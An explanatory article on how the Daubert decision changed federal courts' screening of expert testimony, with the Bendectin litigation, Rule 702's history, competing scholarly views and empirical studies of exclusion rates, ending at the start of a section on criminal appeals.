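# Measured effects of the Daubert decision on the exclusion of expert evidence and on summary judgment

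## How US federal courts screen expert evidence and end cases without trial

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court made federal trial judges responsible for deciding whether expert testimony is relevant and reliable enough for a jury to hear. This is called Daubert screening. The underlying rule, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, covers both criminal and civil cases, but most disputes about screening have concerned civil suits in which someone blames a product for an injury and needs an expert to prove it. Researchers have since tried to measure how often judges excluded experts after the decision, whether more cases ended before trial, and whether defendants gained. Their findings also bear on AI debate, a proposed way to supervise AI in which two AI systems argue opposite answers before a weaker judge. That judge might refuse to credit arguments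 that nobody can check.

### The Bendectin claims

About 17.5 million pregnant women in the United States took Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, between 1957 and 1982, according to the appeals court opinion that the Environmental Law Reporter reprinted as *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995). Families sued the manufacturer, Merrell, over birth defects in their children. *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence* (Gross, 1996) reports about 1,700 suits filed between 1980 and 1991, with some thirty trials. In 1985 an Ohio jury considered 818 of the cases together and found that Bendectin does not cause any birth defects. Plaintiffs won seven verdicts in some two dozen later trials, but by the time Gross wrote, courts had reversed five of them and the other two were on appeal.

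Epidemiological studies compare how often a condition occurs in different groups of people. By 1989 researchers had published 38 of them on Bendectin. None of the researchers concluded that the drug causes birth defects, though in six studies they reported some relationship and judged it insufficient to show a cause.

The Daubert suit was one of the later cases in this series. Two children born with incompletely developed limbs sued Merrell, and Merrell asked for summary judgment, a ruling that ends a claim without trial because no reasonable jury could find for the other side on the evidence. The plaintiffs answered with sworn statements from eight experts. Some relied on tests in animals or cell cultures, and some on the drug's chemical resemblance to suspected toxins. Others had reanalysed published human studies and found a statistical link that the original researchers had not reported.

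In 1989 the trial judge excluded this evidence and granted summary judgment. Two years later the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California and other western states, upheld the result under the Frye test. The test comes from a 1923 murder appeal, which Albright (2023) describes in *A scientist's take on scientific evidence in the courtroom*. James Frye had confessed to killing a Washington doctor and then recanted. His lawyers wanted to call a psychologist who claimed to detect lies from changes in blood pressure. The court refused because the method had not yet gained "general acceptance" in its field. Many state courts still apply that standard. In the Bendectin case, the Ninth Circuit reasoned that scientists accept a reanalysis only after others in the field have scrutinised it. The plaintiffs' experts had produced their reanalysis for the lawsuit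 and had not published any of it.

This was an odd use of Frye. As Gross points out, courts had always understood the test to govern novel techniques, and reanalysing published data is not novel. Only one of the half-dozen earlier federal appeals rulings on Bendectin had cited Frye, and only because that court had already rejected it. The trial judge may not have used Frye at all. Gross reads the 1989 ruling as resting on Rule 703, which concerns the kind of data experts may reasonably rely on, whereas the National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the reference manual for federal judges, describes it as an application of general acceptance. The disagreement matters for measuring Daubert's effects because federal judges were already excluding experts and ending Bendectin cases before 1993 on several different legal grounds, so Daubert did not replace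 a single test that all federal courts had applied.

### The Supreme Court's test

The Supreme Court held unanimously that Frye had not survived the Federal Rules of Evidence, which took effect in 1975 and nowhere mention general acceptance. Seven of the nine justices went on to set out a replacement. The trial judge must find that expert testimony fits a question actually in dispute and that it comes from a reliable method. To judge reliability, the Court offered four factors:

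- whether anyone can test the theory or technique, and whether anyone has
- whether it has been through peer review and publication
- its known or potential rate of error
- whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it

The National Academies count five factors because they list separately the standards that control how a technique operates. The Court said that the inquiry was flexible and the list incomplete. General acceptance, which had been the whole test, became one of several factors.

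The Court presented Daubert as loosening the standard for expert evidence. It said that a rigid requirement of general acceptance was at odds with the "liberal thrust" of the Federal Rules. Four years later, in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner*, it described those rules as allowing a "somewhat broader range of scientific testimony" than earlier law had. If that description was right, judges should have admitted more expert evidence after Daubert.

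But the decision also required judges to examine the science themselves, which they had mostly not had to do before. Under Frye, they could more or less rely on whether the relevant field accepted it. Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the new task would turn trial judges into "amateur scientists". In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, Capra (2024), the long-serving reporter to the committee that drafts the evidence rules, finds language in Daubert to support both lenient and strict judges. A judge inclined to admit evidence can quote the passage that recommends cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, while a strict judge can cite the passage that makes reliability a matter for the judge to decide, on a preponderance of the evidence. So whether exclusions would rise or fall was an empirical question that the opinion alone could not settle.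 Gross, writing three years after the decision, expected it to change practice very little.

### How the case ended

The Supreme Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit without applying its test to the eight experts. The Ninth Circuit could have returned the case to the trial judge but chose to decide the matter itself. Its January 1995 opinion is a good illustration of how the new test works, partly because the court relied so little on the four factors. Most of the experts had reinterpreted other people's studies, and the court thought it made little sense to ask about the error rate of a reinterpretation. It asked instead whether the experts had researched Bendectin before being hired to testify (none claimed to have studied its effect on limb defects) and, if not, whether they had published their work on the drug (none had). That left their credentials and their own assurances that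 the methods were sound, and the judges held that assurances were not enough.

Only one expert, Dr. Palmer, was willing to state that Bendectin had injured these particular children. He gave no testable account of how he had ruled out other causes, so the court excluded his testimony as unreliable. The court thought some of the other experts might be able to show that their methods were reliable if given another chance, but it excluded their testimony for lack of fit.

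California law required the plaintiffs to prove that Bendectin more likely than not caused their injuries. Limb reduction defects occur in roughly one birth in 1,000 even when the mother does not take the drug. If the rate among exposed children were 1.5 in 1,000, two of every three affected children would have had the defect anyway, and the chance that the drug injured any given one of them would be one in three. If exposure multiplies the risk by R, the drug accounts for (R − 1)/R of exposed cases, which exceeds one half only when R is greater than 2. None of the epidemiologists put R above 2. Their evidence, even if sound, therefore tended to show that the drug was probably not the cause in a given case. The court conceded that such a threshold leaves some people whom a drug did injure without compensation.

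The Ninth Circuit upheld summary judgment, ending what the Los Angeles Times described as more than a decade of litigation (*Makers of Drug Bendectin Win Appeals Round*, 1995). The plaintiffs had already lost under the old test, so the new test set by Daubert did not change the outcome of their case.

In the same opinion, the court noted that Daubert is broader than Frye because a method that only a minority of scientists accept may well be good enough. But the party offering the expert must explain the method and show in some objectively verifiable way that the expert followed it. Compared with Frye, Daubert might therefore help experts who carefully explain an unpopular method and hurt those who use a conventional method without explaining it.

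### What Rule 702 requires now

In *Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling on expert evidence only for an abuse of discretion, even when excluding the evidence decides the case. It also allowed judges to examine an expert's conclusion as well as the method, and to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between it and the data. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the judge's duty to screen testimony from scientists to all experts, including engineers and people who testify from experience.

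The original Rule 702 asked only for a qualified witness whose knowledge would assist the jury. An amendment in 2000 wrote the substance of the three decisions into the text, one in 2011 tidied the wording, and another took effect on December 1, 2023. Under the current text, *Rule 702. Testimony by Expert Witnesses* (2023), a qualified expert may testify if the proponent, meaning the party who offers the expert, shows the judge that it is more likely than not that:

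- the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a fact in dispute
- the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data
- reliable principles and methods produced it
- the opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case

The proponent therefore bears the burden of proof. This had been the rule for years, but according to Capra, many courts had been treating gaps in an expert's data, or errors in applying a method, as weaknesses for the jury to weigh. The 2023 amendment was meant to make judges enforce the burden. It also reworded the last requirement to address experts who use a sound method but claim more than it supports. Whether judges changed their rulings in response is an empirical question, and Capra remarks that rulemakers never know if courts will follow a change.

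These rules do not require the judge to decide whether the expert is right. If two experts reach opposite conclusions by reliable methods, the judge should let both testify. Separating method from conclusion is hard in practice, because *Joiner* lets a judge treat a strange conclusion as a sign that the expert made an error in reaching it.

### From exclusion to defeat

A ruling on evidence formally decides what a jury may hear, but Daubert has had its greatest impact before trial, as Berger (2011) observes in *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony*, the same chapter in the previous edition of the judges' manual.

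The plaintiff has the burden of proof on causation. Where the alleged cause is a drug or a chemical, jurors cannot work out the answer from common knowledge, so the plaintiff needs an expert. The defendant usually files two motions together, one to exclude that expert and one for summary judgment. At this stage a judge may consider only material that the parties could present in admissible form at trial. If the judge grants the first motion, the plaintiff has no evidence on a point the plaintiff must prove, no reasonable jury could find for the plaintiff, and the judge grants the second. The defendant need not produce any evidence at all. The plaintiffs in Daubert argued that Merrell's own expert statement was inadmissible, and the Ninth Circuit answered that this was beside the point. (A defendant who loses a causation expert is in a different position, having nothing to prove.)

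In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, a similar case described by the National Academies, the plaintiff had mesothelioma, a cancer, and blamed asbestos fibres that his father had carried home on his clothes from railroad work. Two experts were prepared to testify that this exposure was a substantial factor in the disease, but neither had any information about how much asbestos the father was exposed to at work or how much, if any, had reached the son. Their opinions were not based on sufficient facts, and the claim failed without their testimony.

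An appeal gives the plaintiff limited help. Appeals courts normally review summary judgment without deferring to the trial judge. But if the claim failed because the judge excluded the only expert, the plaintiff has to challenge the exclusion, which, as Berger explains, the appeals court reviews under the deferential standard of *Joiner*. The plaintiff also does not get to try again with a better witness. In *Weisgram v. Marley* (2000), the trial judge let the plaintiffs' experts testify over a challenge, and the plaintiffs won a jury verdict. The appeals court decided that the judge should have excluded the experts, and it gave judgment to the defendants. The Supreme Court refused the plaintiffs a new trial.

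The numbers of exclusions and summary judgments can still change independently. Excluding an expert on a side issue does not end the claim. A judge can also admit an expert's testimony but grant summary judgment because it is too weak to support a verdict. Courts in the Bendectin cases rejected claims both by excluding testimony and by finding it insufficient, sometimes without making clear which they were doing. If judges merely moved from calling evidence insufficient to calling it inadmissible, exclusions would rise but the number of cases ending before trial would not change.

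### Exclusion rate and challenge rate

The exclusion rate and the challenge rate are easy to confuse. The exclusion rate is the share of *challenged* expert evidence that a judge keeps out, in whole or in part. The challenge rate is the share of *all offered* expert evidence that the other side asks the judge to exclude. A judge need not make any findings under Rule 702 unless a party objects, so the exclusion rate does not count experts whom nobody challenges.

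Suppose a court sees 1,000 experts in the year before a change in the law and 1,000 in the year after it (the numbers are invented):

| | Offered | Challenged | Excluded | Challenge rate | Exclusion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 10% | 50% |
| After | 1,000 | 300 | 120 | 30% | 40% |

Judges excluded more than twice as many experts, 12% of all those offered instead of 5%, even though the exclusion rate among challenged experts fell by ten points. Someone who saw only that rate might wrongly conclude that judges had become more lenient. Lawyers who believe that challenges now succeed more easily will bring weaker ones, which lowers the rate. The rate can also rise while judges exclude fewer experts. If lawyers challenged only the 40 worst experts and judges excluded 28 of them, the exclusion rate would be 70%, but fewer than 3% of all experts would be excluded.

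The exclusion rate also depends on whether it includes experts excluded only in part. If 40 of the 120 excluded experts had only one of several opinions excluded, the second year's rate is 27% counting complete exclusions alone and 40% counting both kinds. The 1,000 in the first column may also change. A lawyer who expects the judge to reject an expert may hire a different one or decline the case, and an expert who is never offered appears in neither rate.

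## Three views of what Daubert did to the balance between plaintiffs and defendants

The day after the Supreme Court decided Daubert, the Wall Street Journal reported the ruling as a loss for business. Two years later, a law review author warned that strict judges could use it to make the outlook grim for people suing over toxic substances. Cheng and Yoon (2005) cite both reactions in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, where they considered it clear that Daubert had by then helped defendants in federal courts. Daubert's critics and supporters mostly agree on this but disagree about whether defendants deserved to gain. Other scholars doubt that the legal test made much difference.

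### Evidence that juries could have weighed

Margaret Berger, the Brooklyn Law School professor who wrote the earlier chapter in the judges' manual, was a prominent critic of how judges screened expert evidence under Daubert. In the news report *Increasingly, judges decide what science—if any—a jury hears* (2005), she called the result a radical transformation of the rules of evidence in injury cases. The report covered a supplement to the American Journal of Public Health in which Berger and other lawyers and academics assessed this screening in more than a dozen articles. One of their main arguments was that when judges bar plaintiffs' evidence, fewer of those plaintiffs reach trial.

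Some argue that losing an expert hurts plaintiffs more than defendants because plaintiffs bear the burden of proof. Melnick (2005), in *A Daubert Motion*, concludes that Daubert screening strongly favors defendants. This could happen even if every judge applied Rule 702 equally strictly to both sides.

Berger had seen signs of a tilt toward defendants some years earlier. In *Expert Testimony* (Issues in Science and Technology), a more neutral account of the three Supreme Court rulings, she observed that the plaintiff's expert was ultimately excluded in all three. Appeals courts must give the same deference to a trial judge's decision to admit an expert as to a decision to exclude one, but she was not sure they would tolerate judges who let plaintiffs' experts testify in toxic tort cases, where people blame a drug or chemical for an illness.

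Melnick, who worked at the US National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences, also doubts that judges can evaluate scientific evidence well. Scientists decide whether a chemical causes disease by combining human, animal and laboratory studies, each of which may be unconvincing alone. A judge who assesses each study separately can reject all of them and miss what they establish together. Melnick gives the examples of dioxin and ethylene oxide, which the World Health Organization's cancer agency, IARC, lists as known human carcinogens although the human studies were less than compelling. A judge who insisted on strong human studies would have kept the evidence from a jury.

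Human studies can also arrive late. Regulators cut the US workplace limit for butadiene, an industrial chemical, from 1,000 parts per million to 1, but only more than a decade after researchers had found it to be a potent carcinogen in laboratory animals. Studies of exposed people later confirmed the danger. A worker who sued before then would have had mainly animal studies to offer. (Melnick's examples are chemicals and not lawsuits, so they illustrate a kind of mistake without establishing how often judges make it.)

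He also rejects the Ninth Circuit's Bendectin threshold, which requires that exposure more than double the risk, because an average can hide a vulnerable minority. Suppose that one exposed person in ten faces six times the normal risk and the other nine face no extra risk. The average risk is then 1.5 times normal, which is below the threshold, but if someone in the vulnerable tenth develops the disease, the chance that the exposure caused it is five in six. The plaintiff would still have to show that she belonged to that tenth.

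A study can also miss the harm when a chemical makes a disease start earlier. If a chemical gives people at 55 a cancer they would otherwise have developed at 65, a study that counts cases over whole lifetimes may find no excess, even though each of them lost ten healthy years because of the chemical.

Melnick would let the jury hear such evidence and rely on cross-examination and the defendant's own experts to expose its faults. Yeoman (2007), in *Putting Science in the Dock*, quotes Stanley Feldman, a retired chief justice of the Arizona Supreme Court, who holds a similar view. Feldman accepts that the U.S. Supreme Court had legitimate concerns about science in court, but he thinks Daubert gives judges too much room to follow their personal inclinations, and he calls the remedy "worse than the problem".

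### A correction that some judges resist

David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, agrees with Berger that the change was radical. In the Federalist Society's *The Unfinished Daubert Revolution*, he describes American judges' earlier attitude to most expert testimony as laissez-faire. Cooper (2015), in *Timing and Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts*, quotes a later article in which Bernstein says that almost any qualified expert could testify on any relevant subject in the early 1980s, but by 2000 even the most qualified had to prove that their methods were reliable. Bernstein and others who defend the reliability test consider this an improvement. If plaintiffs had relied more heavily than defendants on unsound experts, even a fair test would help defendants, because it would exclude more of the plaintiffs' experts.

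Victor Schwartz, a lawyer at the defence firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, co-wrote a brief in Daubert for manufacturers' and business groups. He credits it with first suggesting that judges act as gatekeepers under the federal rules. In *The Draining of Daubert and the Recidivism of Junk Science*, Schwartz and Silverman (2007) explain why they do not trust juries to sort good experts from bad. Jurors judge ordinary witnesses by their own experience of life, which is little help when the subject is toxicology. Unlike other witnesses, experts can also give opinions about events they did not observe and rely on hearsay that the jury could not otherwise hear.

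Cross-examination may not make up for this, because the parties choose the experts. Friedman (1994) points out in *The Death and Transfiguration of Frye* that even when expert opinion heavily favours one side, the other can often find an expert willing to contradict it. If 95 scientists in 100 rejected a claim, the jury might still hear one expert for it and one against.

Bendectin is the standard cautionary case, and Schwartz and Silverman stress the verdicts that plaintiffs won despite the science. Merrell stopped selling the drug because of the litigation, although the Food and Drug Administration had never withdrawn its approval. The verdicts therefore affected people outside the courtroom, including pregnant women who might have wanted the drug.

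A company that sells one product to millions of people may also have to defend it against the same claim many times, as Friedman describes. If Merrell had lost the first case on whether Bendectin causes birth defects, it might have been unable to contest the point again, but when it won, the next family could still sue. If each jury had a 5% chance of wrongly blaming the drug, the chance of at least one wrong verdict in thirty trials would be about 79%. On these assumptions, a judge who screens the evidence protects the defendant from a risk that grows with each trial and that no single plaintiff faces.

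Supporters of the screen can also answer Melnick's appeal to public health agencies. IARC considers it prudent to treat a substance with strong animal evidence against it as if it endangered people. That is a sensible policy for preventing disease, but a plaintiff has to prove that the substance more likely than not caused a particular illness. Schachtman Law (2026), a blog that argues for strict screening, praises the new chapter in the judges' manual for dropping Berger's favourable treatment of IARC's evaluations but criticises it for leaving out *Weisgram*. In that case, Justice Ginsburg wrote that parties had been on notice since Daubert of the "exacting standards of reliability" for expert evidence. If they were, a plaintiff who goes to court with a weak expert has taken a known risk.

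Defenders of the ruling think the correction is incomplete. Schwartz and Silverman accept that most federal judges take screening seriously, but compare the results to a roulette wheel. Some judges admitted theories that the expert could easily have tested but had not. Others looked only at an expert's method and ignored speculative conclusions. The Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform (2021) advised lawyers to cite Rule 702 rather than Daubert, partly because some judges dislike Daubert as "tort reform", the movement to limit injury suits. It also complained that a single lenient ruling can let thousands of similar claims proceed.

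This argument depends on the excluded evidence having been unsound. Bendectin is a good example because researchers had studied the drug thoroughly. But many other substances have no comparable human studies, and excluding an expert for lack of them does not show that the expert was wrong.

### A legal test that matters little

Friedman predicted within months of the ruling that it would change how judges explained their decisions about experts but would not dramatically change the decisions themselves. Two of the four Daubert factors, general acceptance and peer review, depend on the approval of other scientists, as the Frye test had. The factors were also vague enough to support either result. The Court did not specify how high an error rate is too high. A judge asking whether scientists accept a DNA test could mean the underlying theory or one laboratory's way of applying it, and scientists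 might accept only the theory. Judges who wanted to end a weak case could still call the evidence insufficient, as some had in the Bendectin cases.

The history of the Bendectin litigation supports him. By Gross's count, Bendectin trials fell from eleven in 1987 to three in 1988, and only three more followed. Federal appeals courts had started to rule in 1987 that the claims could not succeed on the existing science. Gross agreed with the results but thought the judges had reached them by subterfuge, deciding that the experts were wrong and presenting this as a ruling on admissibility or on the standard for summary judgment. Judges willing to do this did not need a new test to reject expert evidence.

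Horvath (2020), in *Federal District Court Decisions on the Admissibility of Expert Witness Testimony*, found the same pattern in 57 toxic tort cases, which suggests that Bendectin was not exceptional. Before Daubert, he argues, judges admitted scientific evidence when they thought the claim had merit and rejected it when the case looked weak. Since then, they have excluded experts and disposed of cases at this stage as often as before and in the same patterns. In his account, scientists never controlled admissibility under Frye, so Daubert could not have transferred that control to judges.

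Fifty-seven cases is a small sample for showing that nothing changed. If the cases were split evenly between the two periods and judges excluded experts in about half of them, the two exclusion rates would have to differ by roughly 26 percentage points before a standard statistical test could rule out chance, so the study could miss quite a large effect. It also covers only toxic torts, where judges may have been unusually strict already. Horvath could not determine what explains judges' rulings since 1993, and he found no clear sign that Daubert had improved outcomes or made judges follow the rules.

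Other scholars think Daubert did change judges, but by making them more alert to weak science rather than through the wording of its test. On this view, often called the convergence thesis, the change reached even judges in states that kept Frye. Bernstein (2001), in *Frye, Frye, Again*, describes state courts that still use Frye as following the lead of federal courts under Daubert. Cheng and Yoon tested the idea by comparing how often defendants moved cases from state to federal court.

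Convergence between Frye and Daubert states fits badly with Horvath's account, in which judges were strict all along, but quite well with either of the other positions. Bernstein, for example, can observe that Frye courts have become stricter and approve of the change. If Daubert changed how judges behave in Frye states, researchers can no longer use those states as a clean comparison group. A study could find no difference between Daubert states and Frye states even though the decision had made judges in both much stricter.

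### Who paid for the research

Some of the main studies had funders with ties to plaintiffs or defendants. Cheng and Yoon received a grant from the Project on Scientific Knowledge and Public Policy (SKAPP). Most of SKAPP's money came from a court-ordered trust set up in the product liability litigation over silicone breast implants. SKAPP also funded Flores and colleagues' 2008 study of expert evidence in South Carolina's federal court.

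Cooper's study came from the Searle Civil Justice Institute, part of the Law & Economics Center at George Mason University, which takes donations from individuals, foundations and corporations. The institute's board proposes topics, advises on projects, reviews every report and helps raise money. In 2015 its members included federal judges, academics, Schwartz, partners at other law firms, and in-house lawyers from Pfizer, Wal-Mart and General Electric, the defendant in *Joiner*. The institute calls the board balanced. Cooper thanks its members for discussing his drafts, and two anonymous reviewers also commented.

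None of this shows that anyone altered a result. Cheng and Yoon, like Cooper, worked largely from court records, which other researchers can check. Funding could more easily affect which questions researchers ask and what they recommend. Cheng and Yoon concluded that a state's choice between Frye and Daubert makes no practical difference, which weakens Schwartz and Silverman's argument that every state should switch to federal-style screening. Cooper urged judges to rule on challenges without unreasonable delay because long cases are expensive, and much of his evidence on expense comes from surveys of companies.

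### Where the three views part

The three views give different answers to five questions:

| | Judges took usable evidence from juries | Judges removed unsound evidence | The legal test matters little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did exclusions rise? | Yes | Yes, though some judges still resist | No (Horvath), or yes under any test (convergence) |
| Did the rule cause the change? | Yes | Yes, where judges enforce it | No: judges were already strict, or became more alert |
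| Did more cases end early? | Yes, including good ones | Yes, mostly weak ones | Judges were already ending weak cases |
| Does the screen treat the sides alike? | No: plaintiffs bear the burden of proof | Yes: plaintiffs' experts fail the same test more often | No settled position |
| Was the excluded evidence unsound? | Often not | Mostly | No settled position |

Few dispute that federal judges began to scrutinize experts more closely. *Ten years of judicial gatekeeping under Daubert* (Cecil, 2005), from the same public health supplement, reports that they became more likely to consider admissibility before trial, to question an expert's reasoning and to limit or exclude the testimony. If so, Horvath's finding may not hold outside toxic torts. But this does not show whether the text of the rule caused the change or judges had become warier of experts.

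Berger and Schwartz would both expect plaintiffs to lose more experts than defendants do, and more claims to fail as a result, so we also can't tell which of them is right by counting exclusions. We would have to examine the excluded testimony and judge whether it was sound.

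## How often experts were excluded before and after 1993

In federal civil cases, judges restricted expert testimony more often after Daubert than before it. Researchers found this increase in written opinions and in judges' reports about their own trials, but found no such increase in criminal appeals. Nobody has tracked every expert offered in the federal courts through to a ruling, so how reliable the civil figures are depends on which experts each study left out.

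### The rise in written opinions

The series that goes back furthest is in *Changes in the Standards for Admitting Expert Evidence in Federal Civil Cases* (2001), a report Lloyd Dixon and Brian Gill wrote for RAND, a non-profit research organisation. A journal version with the same title followed (Dixon and Gill, 2002). They used the legal database Westlaw to collect 399 opinions that federal trial judges issued in civil cases between January 1980 and June 1999, including only those in which one side had challenged the other's expert evidence. They then tracked whether the judge evaluated the reliability of that evidence, found it unreliable, and excluded it.

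All three became more common after 1993. A later study of South Carolina's federal court, citing the journal version, put the exclusion rate at roughly half of the challenged evidence before Daubert and as much as 70% in the years after it. The 70% is the highest of several noisy figures from different periods, and using the highest tends to overstate a trend. *The Stricter Standard* (Jurs and DeVito, 2013) quotes the RAND report's conclusion that judges "scrutinized reliability more carefully and applied stricter standards". Later in the 1990s, the share of evidence that judges found unreliable and the share they excluded both fell again.

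According to Badertscher in *Judges exclude expert testimony*, Dixon told a reporter that the stricter standards might have resulted from Daubert or merely coincided with it. He and Gill also thought it was too early to tell whether the tougher screening had helped. They left open how well judges screen expert evidence, how much time and money the screening takes, and how it affects trial outcomes.

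The bigger difficulty is that judges do not write an opinion on every challenge. They often rule from the bench, and Westlaw does not receive everything they write. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that judges exclude 40 of every 100 challenged experts both before and after 1993. Before 1993, they write opinions on 20 of the 40 exclusions and 20 of the 60 admissions, so the exclusion rate in the opinions is 50%. Afterwards, judges who exclude an expert expect an appeal and explain themselves more often. If they now write opinions on 35 exclusions and 15 admissions, the rate in the opinions rises to 70%, even though judges exclude the same share of experts as before.

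Risinger (2000), in *Navigating Expert Reliability*, found 29 federal trial court opinions citing Frye in the six years before Daubert, 17 of them in civil cases. In the same length of time afterwards, he found 649 opinions citing Daubert, 584 of them in civil cases, a 34-fold increase in civil opinions. Much of that increase comes from his search terms, because civil challenges had rarely rested on Frye. Dixon and Gill avoided this problem by selecting opinions that involved a challenge to an expert, whichever precedent the judge cited, but they could not include unwritten rulings.

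Counting motions instead of opinions would help. Cooper and Sibery did this for 2,127 motions in *Timing of Disposition of Daubert Motions in Federal District Courts*, but their sample starts in 2003, so it can't show how exclusion changed after Daubert.

### What judges reported about their latest trial

A survey can capture rulings that never reached a database. The Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, sent a survey to every active federal trial judge in November 1991 and in November 1998, after *Joiner* but before the Supreme Court heard *Kumho Tire*. It asked judges about their most recent civil trial in which an expert had testified, and in 1998 it warned them not to substitute an earlier, more interesting trial. Krafka, Dunn and colleagues (2002), in *Judge and Attorney Experiences, Practices, and Concerns Regarding Expert Testimony*, report that judges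 had limited or excluded some expert testimony in 25% of the 1991 trials and 41% of the 1998 trials.

With about 300 trials in each survey, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than seven percentage points. The mix of trials, the kinds of experts who testified and the issues they addressed also changed little. That makes the comparison more reliable than one between two sets of written opinions.

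These percentages are shares of trials, though, while RAND's are shares of challenged evidence. Nobody disputed admissibility in 46% of the 1998 trials. Judges very rarely raised the matter themselves, so nearly all of the 41% of trials with restricted testimony must be among the 54% with a dispute. Judges therefore restricted at least some testimony in about three-quarters of the trials where admissibility was disputed. This figure is still not comparable with RAND's 70%, because the average trial had more than four experts, and a trial counts even if the judge restricted only one opinion of one expert.

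Complete exclusion was much rarer. In 1999 the Center also surveyed the lead lawyers from the trials that judges had described, and 302 replied. Of these, 32% said that their client had retained an expert who did not testify. Within that group, 15% gave a judge's ruling as a reason, or about one in twenty of all who replied, while 56% had retained a potential witness and then decided not to call them. The lawyers did not have to say whether fear of a challenge was the reason for that decision.

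The survey covers only trials with at least one testifying expert, so it misses cases in which the judge excluded every expert. It probably missed more of these cases in 1998 than in 1991, because judges had begun to rule earlier. In 1991, judges reported ruling on a motion in limine, a request made before trial to keep evidence out, in 32% of cases, and on an objection during the trial in 79%. In 1998, in trials with a dispute, the figures were 72% and 64%. An early ruling is more likely to end the case and so remove it from the survey. Krafka and colleagues therefore think the true increase was probably larger than 16 points.

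Their response rate also fell, from 65% to 51%, perhaps because the second questionnaire was longer. If judges with a strong interest in expert evidence were more likely to reply in 1998, the survey would exaggerate the rise. There would have been no rise only if the judges who did not reply had restricted testimony in only about 8% of their trials, assuming that the 1991 figure was accurate. The researchers found no meaningful differences between late and prompt replies. When they asked 21 judges why they had not answered, most said that they were too busy, that the form had come at a bad time or that it was too long. It is harder to rule out that judges remembered or reported restrictions more readily in 1998 because they knew by then that they were supposed to be gatekeepers.

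In his ten-year review, Cecil, who worked on these surveys, treats the studies of published cases as confirming the survey results. Both show a change in the same direction. Because written opinions and trials leave out different cases, this agreement is some evidence for the direction of the change, but it doesn't establish the size.

### Challenges that ended without a ruling

The SKAPP-funded study of South Carolina's federal court comes closest to counting every expert. Judges there required lawyers to file unusually detailed information about their experts, so the researchers could find experts whom nobody had challenged. They compared 91 civil cases from 1991 and 1992 with 100 from 2005 and 2006. The parties retained 393 experts in the earlier cases and 399 in the later ones.

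Motions in limine against experts rose from 10 in the first period to 32 in the second. About 2.5% of experts were challenged in the first period and 8% in the second, or slightly less if some experts faced more than one motion. Almost all of the increase came from challenges to plaintiffs' experts, which rose from 7 to 28. The statistical evidence for the increase is weaker than it looks, because a few cases had several motions each and one had six. The number of cases with any challenge rose from 8 to 17, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance.

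Even in the second period, more than nine in ten experts went unchallenged. If judges had granted all 32 motions, they would have excluded 8% of the experts. This is compatible with RAND's 70% figure, which covers only challenged evidence.

Judges ruled on six of the 42 motions, and the parties settled the other cases before a ruling. The one motion decided in the earlier period succeeded in part. Of the five decided in the later period, three succeeded and two succeeded in part. Counting partial successes, the exclusion rate is 100% in both periods, so it cannot show whether judges became stricter. Only one of the six rulings rested on Daubert. In that case, the judge excluded a fire expert who was critical to the plaintiff's claim, and the jury found for the defendant.

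Settlements can also skew the results of the other studies. A plaintiff whose expert is clearly likely to be excluded may accept a small settlement before the judge rules, and a defendant whose motion to exclude seems sure to fail may pay to settle. Depending on which happens more often, the remaining rulings can make judges look more lenient or stricter than they are.

This comparison also spans about thirteen years, during which the Supreme Court decided *Joiner* and *Kumho Tire* and Rule 702 changed. In interviews, federal judges reminded the researchers that Daubert was one of many measures the courts had adopted to cope with heavy caseloads and more expert evidence. The number of medical and health experts fell from 240 to 111, and the number of engineers and other technical experts rose from 47 to 115, though the mix of lawsuits was similar. The researchers had to identify the older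 cases from a different kind of court filing, which may account for some of the difference.

### Why the exclusion rate fell again

Dixon and Gill attributed the later decline in exclusions in their data to lawyers offering better evidence once they saw what judges were rejecting.

For example, a newly strict judge might exclude 70 of 100 challenged experts. If lawyers then stop offering half of those 70, the judge sees 65 challenged experts and excludes the 35 who still fail the test, or 54%. The exclusion rate has fallen by 16 points although the judge applies the same standard. If the lawyers also find 35 sound replacements, whom the other side challenges unsuccessfully, the rate drops to 35%.

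| | Challenged | Excluded | Exclusion rate | Of the original 70, kept from the jury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict judge, lawyers have not adapted | 100 | 70 | 70% | 70 |
| Lawyers drop 35 experts | 65 | 35 | 54% | 70 |
| Lawyers replace those 35 with sound experts | 100 | 35 | 35% | 70 |
| Lawyers do nothing, judge relaxes | 100 | 54 | 54% | 54 |

The second and fourth rows have the same exclusion rate, but the jury hears none of the 70 experts who fail the strict test if lawyers have adapted, and 16 of them if the judge has relaxed. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher needs to know how many experts lawyers considered but never offered, which court records seldom contain.

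Some independent evidence suggests that litigants adapted. In South Carolina, plaintiffs retained an average of 3.2 experts per case in the early 1990s and 2.1 in the mid-2000s, while the average for defendants did not change significantly. In the Federal Judicial Center's surveys, the average number of experts testifying per trial fell from 4.8 to 4.3. Lawyers told the Center that since Daubert they had checked their own experts' credentials more carefully and become more involved in preparing the testimony.

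The same lawyers said they were filing more motions against the other side's experts. If the extra motions were weaker, they would also have lowered the exclusion rate. The decline could therefore reflect better experts, weaker challenges, more lenient judges or some combination of these. Adaptation is the most natural reading because judges also found less of the evidence unreliable, but weaker challenges would have lowered that figure too. RAND's series ends in mid-1999, before lawyers had much time to react to that year's *Kumho Tire* decision.

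If adaptation caused most of the later decline in RAND's figures, the peak is a better guide than the lower figures to how much stricter judges had become. But even the peak understates the change if some lawyers had already begun to drop experts by then.

### Criminal appeals

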